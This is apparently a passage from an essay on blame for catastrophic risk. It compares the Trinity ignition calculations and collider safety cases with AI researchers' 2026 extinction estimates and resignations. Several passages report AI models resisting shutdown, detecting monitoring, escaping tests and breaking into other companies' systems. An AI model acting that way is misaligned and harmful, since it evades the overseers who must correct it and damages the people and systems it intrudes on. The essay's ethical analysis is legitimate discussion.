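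J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem. In a 1991 interview published by Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and had quickly persuaded the others. Konopinski then did more thorough calculations at Los Alamos.

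The best-known version of those calculations is a report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They reasoned that the reaction could spread only if burning nitrogen produced energy faster than the hot air lost it. Most of that loss is radiation from electrons, which escapes because the air is transparent to it. Where they were unsure of the physics, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy. Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, about 1.6, at a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could have produced in a large enough volume of air.

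They nevertheless ended by saying that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". Häggström quotes this sentence as a sign of how little the physicists knew when they went ahead with the Trinity test in New Mexico, the first nuclear explosion. But the report is dated August 1946, more than a year after the test on 16 July 1945. Jason Matheny, as director of the Georgetown University research centre CSET, claimed that nobody did the calculations showing ignition to be impossible until after the test. But Bethe said that the matter was "absolutely clear" beforehand.

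The other evidence suggests that the physicists were confident but not quite certain. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts. When James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw how long the flash lasted, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. David Hawkins, the project's historian, wrote in his 1947 technical history that "science and common sense" assured that ignition was impossible, as quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. But Daniel Ellsberg reported that Hawkins firmly told him they had never shown the chance to be zero, according to *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018), a blog post about Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine*.

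Bethe's wording grew stronger over the years. Time magazine reported that he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In 1976 he called it "simply impossible", and in 1991 "absolute nonsense". Hindsight bias may explain some of the change, but he also had better evidence by 1976.

### Compton's three in a million

A 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on a conversation with Compton, is the source of the often-repeated claim that the physicists agreed on an acceptable risk of destroying the world, just under three in a million. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. Horgan gives the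 figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

In 1945, about 2.3 billion people were alive, so a risk of three in a million came to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton would have been imposing that risk on people who knew nothing about it. He also told Buck it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any such chance to build the bomb before they did.

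There are good reasons to doubt the figure. Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had never seen the calculations. Nautilus notes that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and raises the question of how much of the interview took place. A newsletter from the campaign group Salisbury CND (2025), which draws on Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, says the scientists had to rule out the danger altogether, which is a stricter condition. It is also unclear what calculation could have produced three in a million, since Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared rates of energy gain and loss and gave no probability.

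A much higher estimate has even weaker support. Ellsberg quotes a source who said Fermi thought it would take a miracle to ignite the atmosphere, and put the chance of a miracle at about ten percent. This matches Ben's estimate, but it sounds like a joke. Bethe recalled that Fermi offered bets on the end of the world to relieve the tension before the test, and didn't believe in the danger. Fermi may also have had a serious point. According to the Salisbury newsletter, he thought ignition was unlikely but worried that such extreme heat might produce some undiscovered effect.

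### Whether the physicists were to blame

It is too generous to excuse the scientists solely because the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere. The same defence would clear a project leader who had dismissed Teller's question and tested the bomb without asking anyone to look into it.

Bethe has a better defence because his evidence was good. Bethe (1946) explained it to the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A bomb of that time heated the surrounding air or water to around a million degrees, whereas the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Even there, the most important reactions take millions of years. Physicists routinely studied higher energies in laboratories, so the calculation didn't depend on guesses about unexplored physics. He concluded that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins", but said that any improved bomb would need its own detailed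 examination before a test.

Physicists checked the conclusion again in 1975, after an article by the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived Buck's figure. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), the director of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory reported new calculations that used measured reaction rates, increased well beyond plausible values. His staff simulated a 375-megaton explosion, about 25 times the largest American test. The nitrogen reactions stopped almost at once, after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. Fusion added only 0.006% to the energy of a 500-megaton explosion in a model ocean with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the form of hydrogen that fuses most easily there. These results are much stronger evidence that Bethe was right than humanity's survival is.

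Compton is harder to judge. If Bethe was right that Compton never saw the calculations, he had to rely on other people's assurances, as most managers do. He at least took the danger seriously and, by his own account, was ready to stop the project because of it. But if he believed that a nearly three-in-a-million chance of catastrophe remained, he needed a justification for taking it. He and Oppenheimer had feared that Germany would build the bomb first, but Germany surrendered ten weeks before the test.

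If Fermi had meant his ten percent estimate seriously, he would resemble the thief who threw away a baby's candy without knowing it was poisoned. The best evidence indicated that the test was safe, but he would have gone along with it while believing it had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. Bethe's calculation would not excuse him, because he would not have believed it.

The physicists who had studied and trusted the calculations were blameless for the risk of igniting the atmosphere, because they had good reason to think it was negligible. They would have been blameless even if some unknown effect had proved them wrong. None of this bears on whether they were to blame for Hiroshima.

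The scientists can still be criticised for deciding in secret. Ellsberg's account contains no record that they told an American president about the danger. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote to Bethe in March 1946 that the case for taking even a tiny risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He was worried about an underwater test planned for that year, and about how the public would react if it later learned that scientists had relied on a flimsy argument. The argument was not flimsy, but only a small circle could have known that in 1945.

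### A prediction that failed

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of four to eight megatons, but it produced fifteen (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, 2008). They understood the relevant theory but had left out of their model the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

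This mistake was made by experts at the laboratory that had ruled out atmospheric ignition, and they had every reason to get the answer right. Their prediction was off by a factor of about two to four, more than the smallest margin of 1.6 in the report by Konopinski and his co-authors. An error of that size would not have made Trinity dangerous, because the 1.6 margin applied only at unattainable temperatures and already rested on exaggerated assumptions. But the mistake shows that a careful calculation can omit something important without anyone noticing.

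The designers' blame depends on whether a competent physicist would have checked lithium-7. If so, they were negligent, and outcome-based views count the fisherman's death against them. If not, they resemble Williams's faultless lorry driver, except that they chose to set off a bomb.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Particle colliders smash atoms or their components together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York, and again before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva, critics raised the possibility of three disasters. A collision might produce a black hole that swallowed the earth. It might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might shift empty space into a lower energy state, in which nothing could live.

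Physicists' main reply was that cosmic rays strike the moon and the stars all the time, often with more energy than any collider can reach, without destroying them. This argument needs some refinement, because a dangerous particle created by a cosmic ray would probably fly off at great speed, whereas one made by the head-on collision of two beams might stay on Earth.

The first attempts to put a number on the risk went badly. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a review for RHIC led by Wit Busza found that, on one set of assumptions, the chance of catastrophe was below one in 5,000, and described this as "a comfortable margin of error". After the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the analysis, the reviewers changed the bound to one in 50,000 and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. With six billion people alive, a one in 5,000 chance of killing everyone would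 mean 1.2 million expected deaths. The reviewers surely thought the real risk was far below this upper limit, but it is strange to find such a limit comfortable.

Another team calculated that the risk was at most two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and his co-authors count about 30 steps in that team's argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

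Their general point is that a safety report can tell us only how likely a disaster is *if its argument is sound*. The report may say one in a billion, but its writers are not so reliable that they would make a serious mistake only once in a billion reports. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose the report gives one in a billion, the chance that its argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in ten thousand. The two parts of the sum are then

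0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure. Almost all of that comes from the second part. Ord and his co-authors use one in a thousand for the last figure as well, which raises the total to one in a million. They consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw optimistic, since one statistical study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

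The formula also helps with the dispute over Compton's number. Bethe was right about nitrogen when he insisted that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities", but Compton had to decide how far to trust him. If Compton thought there was a one in a thousand chance that Bethe's argument was flawed, and a 0.3% chance of ignition if it was, he should have put the risk at three in a million. There is no evidence that he reasoned this way, but it would have been sensible to assign a small probability to something the experts had called impossible.

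The weak point is that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. People often give bad arguments for true conclusions, and RHIC's safety argument is an example. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued that its safety argument had overlooked the anthropic shadow. They repaired the argument and put the risk at no more than one in a trillion a year, which is lower than the original limit. If Thomas is right that there is no such shadow, the argument may have needed less repair than they thought.

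*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) relies too heavily on the chance of error. Michelangelo Mangano, who helped to write a safety analysis of the LHC, had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper responds that the safety assessment may have a one-in-ten or one-in-a-hundred chance of being wrong, and that this chance mostly determines the upper limit on the risk. It concedes that an error in the assessment would not make the collider dangerous. The upper limit is therefore a poor guide to the actual risk, which may be far lower.

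Several independent arguments protect against error better than a more precise risk estimate does. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three in their LHC analysis, all of which would have to fail for tiny black holes to be dangerous. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate immediately. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have left some inside the earth without destroying it. If they were both stable and uncharged, any that could consume the earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

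Ord and his co-authors were still not satisfied. They supposed for illustration that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive and a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the safety case was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume it was without further argument. I think a physicist could reasonably have assumed it, given how strange the laws of nature would need to be for all three arguments to fail, but should have had to defend the assumption.

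One objection is that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that harmless either. They answer that there is no known way for a pencil to destroy the world, so holding it seems just as likely to do so as dropping it, and the two risks cancel out.

### Scientists convicted for reassuring people

People who misjudge a risk can face legal consequences even if they had no part in creating it. In early 2009, months of small tremors frightened the residents of L'Aquila, in central Italy. Six scientists and a civil protection official met there on 31 March to assess the danger. Before the meeting, the official told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

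In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake and sentenced them to six years in prison. The prosecution accused them of assessing the risk carelessly and giving false reassurance, which led some residents to stay indoors when they would otherwise have slept outside. It did not claim that they should have predicted the earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence to two years.

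The earthquake would have happened whatever the L'Aquila scientists said, and the worst they could have done was leave people less prepared for it, whereas the physicists at Trinity would have caused any catastrophe themselves. L'Aquila is therefore a precedent for somebody who wrongly tells the public that AI is safe, but a poor one for Ben, who helps build AI and says it is dangerous. Farid could be blamed both for helping create a risk and for wrongly reassuring people about it if he told them not to worry about a system he was training.

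### What the physicists had that AI developers lack

With both the atomic bomb and AI, the people who judged whether the project was safe were working on it or close to those who were, and hardly anyone else could check their reasoning or refuse the risk. Like the AI developers, the bomb builders feared that a rival would succeed first. Häggström adds that OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in 2023 with a call for further research much like the one that ends the ignition report.

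The probabilities are very different.

| Case | Chance of catastrophe | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity test | none, according to Bethe; just under 3 in a million, according to Buck | calculations of energy gained and lost; the origin of Buck's number is unclear |
| RHIC | below 1 in 50,000 in one revised review; below 2 in a billion a year in another study | physical theory and observations of space |
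| LHC | below 10⁻⁴⁰ in Mangano's spoken remarks | physical theory and observations of stars |
| Advanced AI | 10% according to Ben, 0.1% according to Farid | personal judgement |

Ben's estimate is more than 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton, and even Farid's is more than 300 times that limit. If Compton was right that three in a million was the highest risk anyone could accept, both of them should have stopped long ago. They could reply that AI has greater potential benefits than the bomb did, but those benefits would have to be far greater to justify such risks.

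The chance that the argument behind an estimate is flawed also matters less to Ben than to the physicists. Ord and his co-authors point out that it hardly changes an estimate that is already large, and might move 10% to 10.001%. It matters more to Farid, whose estimate is much lower. If an AI company announced that the risk from its next model was one in a billion, the main question would be how likely the company was to be wrong.

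The physicists' risk estimates differ from Ben's even more in the quality of the calculations than in the numbers. Kent could find mistakes in the Brookhaven review because its writers had set out their assumptions. Konopinski and his colleagues could list the nuclei in air and work out how much energy each reaction would release. Nobody can make a comparable calculation about the goals of an AI system that does not yet exist, so although Ben may have good reasons for saying 10% rather than 1%, he cannot show a critic exactly where an estimate of 1% goes wrong.

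Theory could also settle, or nearly settle, the physicists' question. They exaggerated every danger they could think of and still found that the fire would go out. AI researchers who made the most pessimistic assumption at every uncertain point would conclude that the system kills everyone. They also have no evidence like the cosmic rays, because their experiment has not been happening in nature for billions of years. This doesn't prove that AI will be a catastrophe, but it means that Ben cannot use Bethe's defence. Bethe went ahead because he had good evidence that there was no danger, while Ben goes ahead despite believing that there is one.

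## What AI researchers have said about the risk while building it

Several AI researchers have published estimates of the danger from AI under their own names while still building it, and some have explained why they carried on. Anyone who judges them later will have better evidence of their beliefs than historians have of Compton's. Historians can only guess what he believed in 1945 about the chance of setting fire to the atmosphere.

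### Warnings and surveys before 2026

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that preventing extinction by AI should be "a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of three companies building the technology. Their signatures show that they considered extinction a serious possibility, but the statement gave no probability.

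*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at 10–25%. In 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Neither phrase has to mean extinction, since a war that killed a billion people would fit both.

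In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. Ben's 10% is therefore above the median but not unusual.

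In an earlier survey, from 2022, the typical answer was also 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when respondents were asked specifically about this happening because people lost control of AI. Loss of control is only one way it could happen, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. The difference must come from the wording or the choice of respondents.

Grace's survey is three years old, but researchers still rely on it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) uses it as the human benchmark for 241 language models' answers to the same question, though the models' answers are not evidence of what any researcher believes.

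*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from late 2025. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. On average, these experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments added no new safety measures. This is far higher than Grace's 5%, but it covers less severe events. A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society, so Hurricane Katrina would have qualified on its financial losses alone.

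### September 2026

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting AI systems to try to do the right thing by human standards. He described large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them, and said that OpenAI was becoming less able to monitor its models by reading their written reasoning. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

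He also explained that OpenAI was steering its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, because he thought there was no other way to stay at the frontier. Two days later, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. This doesn't strictly contradict the essay, since Pachocki wrote "for much longer" and not "any longer". But he also wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, and anyone judging him later will be able to check whether it did.

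Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On X, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said that staff at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

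Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before their shares vested. He left with no Anthropic shares, weeks before an expected share sale that could have valued the company at $2 trillion, though he still had equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so.

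Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one. He also stressed that current models posed little risk, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

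Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years. He added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

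Other researchers gave higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow down. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Anthropic had dropped a unilateral commitment under that policy in February. Anthropic also said the world would benefit if AI companies had a lawful, verifiable way to work together to pace the release of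 powerful models. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki and some of Anthropic's founders, had asked the US government to support tools for doing this.

A motorist who campaigns for a speed limit and drives at 200 km/h until it becomes law can't plead ignorance of the danger. The companies would say their position is different, because someone worse will overtake them if they slow down alone. None of these statements establish the facts needed to judge whether this is a good excuse.

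### Ninety-three pages of warnings to investors

In October, Anthropic repeated its warnings in the prospectus for its share sale, telling investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The risk section took up 93 of the 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mills (2026) found in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's equivalent.

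One of the dangers Anthropic listed was that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, reports that an earlier version of the filing also described models that resist being shut down. The company said that some models can detect when people are monitoring them, which makes their safety harder to assess, and emphasised that it had to keep releasing new models to stay competitive.

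The prospectus is good evidence that Anthropic's leadership knew of the danger, since they approved it with lawyers at hand. It is poor evidence of how likely they thought the danger was, because companies have to disclose risks to investors and often list remote ones to protect themselves from lawsuits. The disclosure also didn't let readers withhold consent to the risk of extinction, since anyone who declined to buy shares because of it would face the same risk as the people who bought them.

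### What an estimate proves about the person who gives it

Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and a published estimate like Hubinger's is about as good as evidence of that awareness gets. It is much weaker evidence of anyone else's awareness. When Coxon and Marks describe what "the people building AI" believe, they are generalising about thousands of colleagues, and a fair judge would want to know what each one thought. Coxon's account suggests they differ. If he is right, many people at OpenAI resemble Greta, who never took in the danger, and many at Anthropic resemble Ben. The staff he credits with understanding the risk would then be the more reckless, unless something justifies their work.

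Marks's remark about seniority matters because senior people have the most control over a company. If the most worried people also decide whether to train the next model, they can't blame the decision on managers who failed to understand the risk. But the remark is one employee's impression. If it's true, the reason may be that senior staff see unreleased models before others do, or that people who worried about AI founded the company and hired others like themselves.

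Some critics think the warnings are advertising, meant to suggest that a product powerful enough to end the world must be worth investing in. Coxon denied that his was a stunt, and giving up his Anthropic shares makes him more credible. Hubinger stayed, so he gave up less by posting, but he admitted that his employer has no plan to control its future products, which companies don't usually advertise. Even if the critics are right, the speakers are still open to blame. They wouldn't have been reckless about extinction, but they would have frightened millions of people for money by exaggerating a danger they didn't believe in.

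The public record may understate what people believe. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Outsiders cannot check this, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon produced no emails, screenshots or examples of specific misconduct. Her complaint is fair if the charge is that the companies ignored particular warnings, but it matters less if the charge is that they knowingly run an enormous risk, because Hubinger confirmed the belief and the companies' products are public.

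Greta's position also changed in September. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within days. When the AI researcher Jan Leike similarly resigned from OpenAI in 2024, his post had 6.1 million. As Lichtenberg points out, a warning can spread for arbitrary reasons, so its popularity doesn't make it true. But this much publicity gave anyone who works on AI and still hasn't looked into the danger a very clear prompt to do so.

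Before comparing the estimates, a judge has to see what each one was an estimate of.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | median 5%, mean 16.2% | extinction, or equally permanent and severe disempowerment | none given | none |
| Amodei | 10–25% | something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation | none given | none given |
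| Delphi experts, 2025 | 21.5% | a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, such as a million deaths | to 2030 | no new safety measures |
| Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills everyone | ten years | none given |
| Irving | about 50% | extinction | none given | none given |
| Williams | 70% | extinction | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Hubinger's 10% over ten years corresponds to a steady risk of about 1% a year, and Williams's 70% over three years to about 33% a year. On the face of it, Williams thinks the danger is some thirty times as great. But his figure applies only if nobody slows the race. If he thought there was an even chance of a slowdown that would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be

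0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%

Journalists add to the confusion by describing the same estimate differently. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, has given a figure of 10–20%. Lichtenberg reports this as the chance of a catastrophe, and Axios as the chance of human extinction. A historian would need Hinton's exact words to tell whether he had foreseen humanity's replacement.

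### Why 10% doesn't show that the work is unjustified

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic carries on. If it closed and less careful companies took over its customers and staff, the chance might rise to 12%, and carrying on would be the safer choice. If its closure instead shocked governments into stopping the race, the chance might fall to 6%. Hubinger's estimate is compatible with either possibility because it covers only the case where Anthropic continues.

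There are reasons to distrust a company's convenient assumption that its rivals are worse. Every company can say this, but at most one can be the most careful. Coxon told Axios that insiders sometimes show "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps them justify pressing ahead. The Next Web reports that he also argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone. That objection would remain even if Anthropic's calculation were correct, just as a trustee may not gamble with children's money even if the odds are good.

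An estimate of the total danger also doesn't show whether the person giving it is adding to the danger or reducing it. Suppose a company's training team raises the chance of extinction from 8% to 11%, and its safety team then lowers it to 10%. Members of both teams can truthfully say "I work here and I think there's a 10% chance we all die", but the training team has added 240 million expected deaths and the safety team has prevented 80 million.

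Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger, but it would be a mistake to treat them alike for that reason. Coxon's job was to help make models more capable, so he was in a position much like Ben's until he resigned. Hubinger's job is to make models safer. If he succeeds, his estimate of 10% is a reason to do that job, much as a high risk of fire is a reason to become a firefighter.

Safety work and capability work overlap, though. Pachocki says that OpenAI's progress on alignment has generally been tied to its overall progress on AI. His example is training models on human feedback about their answers, which helped align them and was also key to building the first AI assistants. Suppose the safety team's methods also let the company release a stronger model a year sooner, and that this adds two percentage points of risk. The team would then have raised the risk by one point overall, even though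 all its members meant to lower it. They would still have a better excuse than the training team, provided they had considered whether this might happen.

### Whom experts hold responsible

The Delphi experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how responsible different groups are for dealing with each of 24 risks. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all of the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for most of them. Members of the public and others affected by AI usually scored 2 or 3, though the experts thought these groups were among the most vulnerable.

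This doesn't mean the experts blame developers that much. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (whether someone should lead the effort to address a risk), capability (whether they have the skills and resources for it) and causal influence (how far they contribute to the harm). A fire brigade has the obligation and capability to put out a fire it didn't start. The ratings therefore concern what developers ought to do from now on. Having such a duty is not a fault, though people can be blamed for neglecting it.

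The experts also rated developers as a group, so the study doesn't show how much responsibility falls on one engineer. One participant held developers primarily responsible because they decide how a model is designed. That reasoning applies to the people who make such decisions, and less clearly to Ben, who may only carry them out.

The experts also estimated how far the risks would fall if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. The chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%, and from competition between developers it fell from 16.6% to about 7%. If they are right, companies and governments could remove a large part of the danger at modest cost. This result bears more directly on recklessness, because a risk is much harder to justify when the person taking it could have halved it at modest cost, even if the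 rest can't be avoided without giving up something valuable.

Saeri and colleagues explain that developers may not make the effort because a company that slows down for safety pays the whole cost itself, while the benefits go mostly to other people. This may lessen the blame on a single company that would lose its business by acting alone, but it does not lessen the blame on a company that lobbies against rules that would also bind all its competitors.

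### What the critics and defenders assume about blame

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks people who fear AI have been far too polite. He argues that nobody will believe their warnings while they stay on friendly terms with the people they accuse of endangering everyone's children. He wants critics to call the industry's leaders, developers and investors evil, and to shun them until they leave and speak out. He includes the companies' safety researchers, whose work he regards as public relations.

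Miller's position requires a risk-imposition view, since he condemns people for a catastrophe that has not happened. Elmore expects the public to demand trials once a disaster makes the danger feel real, but Miller wants the blame to come first. He has a good practical reason, since after extinction it would be too late to blame anyone. But he moves quickly from calling the work wrong to calling the people who do it wicked. One person who answered him was willing to call the work evil but not everyone who does it, which separates wrongdoing from blameworthiness. Another, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that they had the job because they took the risk seriously.

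Miller's best evidence about individuals is that the companies pay many of their staff enough to make them disregard their doubts. That would make those employees' motives worse, but it would have to be shown case by case, and Coxon is a counterexample. Stigma on this scale could also backfire. If Hubinger is treated worse for his candour than a colleague who keeps quiet, the colleague will learn to stay quiet.

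In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport is as angry as Miller but doesn't share his fear. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own and threaten humanity's existence. He is appalled that people at Anthropic think they are building something that could kill everyone and keep building it.

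If Newport is right about the technology, Hubinger and his colleagues are like the thief who threw away a baby's candy without knowing it was poisoned. They believe they are endangering humanity but aren't, so he can condemn them for endangering it only by a belief-relative standard. That position is coherent, and it explains how someone can find the same people both deluded and culpable. But it would be odd if this were his whole complaint, since he could then resolve it by persuading them that their work is harmless.

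Newport's second complaint doesn't depend on their beliefs. He thinks companies are giving powerful hacking tools to agents that run for days without supervision, which he compares to mounting Gatling guns on horses and letting them loose in Times Square. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, so the danger is real. But Newport goes too far in writing that Anthropic's staff declared they had no interest in stopping. Neither post he quotes contains such a declaration, and the company said it would support a way for the whole industry to slow down.

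Security specialists tend to judge such incidents by the usual standards of their field. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents had "generally been security incidents", which better practice could help prevent. On that view, the companies were negligent, for example in leaving a test system connected to the internet. Anthropic at first described three break-ins by its models as mainly operational failures. After finding a fourth, it said that the models' own recklessness had also contributed. A company that knows this and runs the same kind of test again has a weaker claim that it was merely careless.

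Some researchers think there is almost no risk to be blamed for. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that extinction by a rogue AI was extremely unlikely. They wrote that a superintelligent AI would have good reason to preserve humanity, because AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. It could do without people only if machines ran the entire economy, they argued, and people would have many chances to intervene before then. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so his position resembles Farid's. He is not reckless if the evidence supports him, and he is at most negligent if he has given the disagreement too little weight.

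Their argument works better against extinction than against replacement in general, because an AI that needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive but not to leave them in charge.

They also suggested that most AI researchers keep working because, at some level, they recognise that extinction is a distant prospect. They implied that anyone who truly found it plausible would want to stop all AI research at once. This charitable explanation may fit many people in Grace's survey, but it doesn't fit Hubinger, who says he finds extinction plausible and stays in his job. Either he doesn't fully believe his own figure, or he thinks he does more good inside the company than outside it.

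People who stay for the second reason are also relying on a view of blame, namely that it depends on the difference a person makes, or reasonably expects to make, and not on belonging to a group that endangers everyone. Miller rejects this view, and Coxon seems to no longer find it sufficient. The defence is respectable if the person can say how their work reduces the danger and would notice if it stopped doing so. Hubinger admits that there is no plan yet, which is a reason for people to work on the problem but also makes it harder to be confident that their work will succeed in time.

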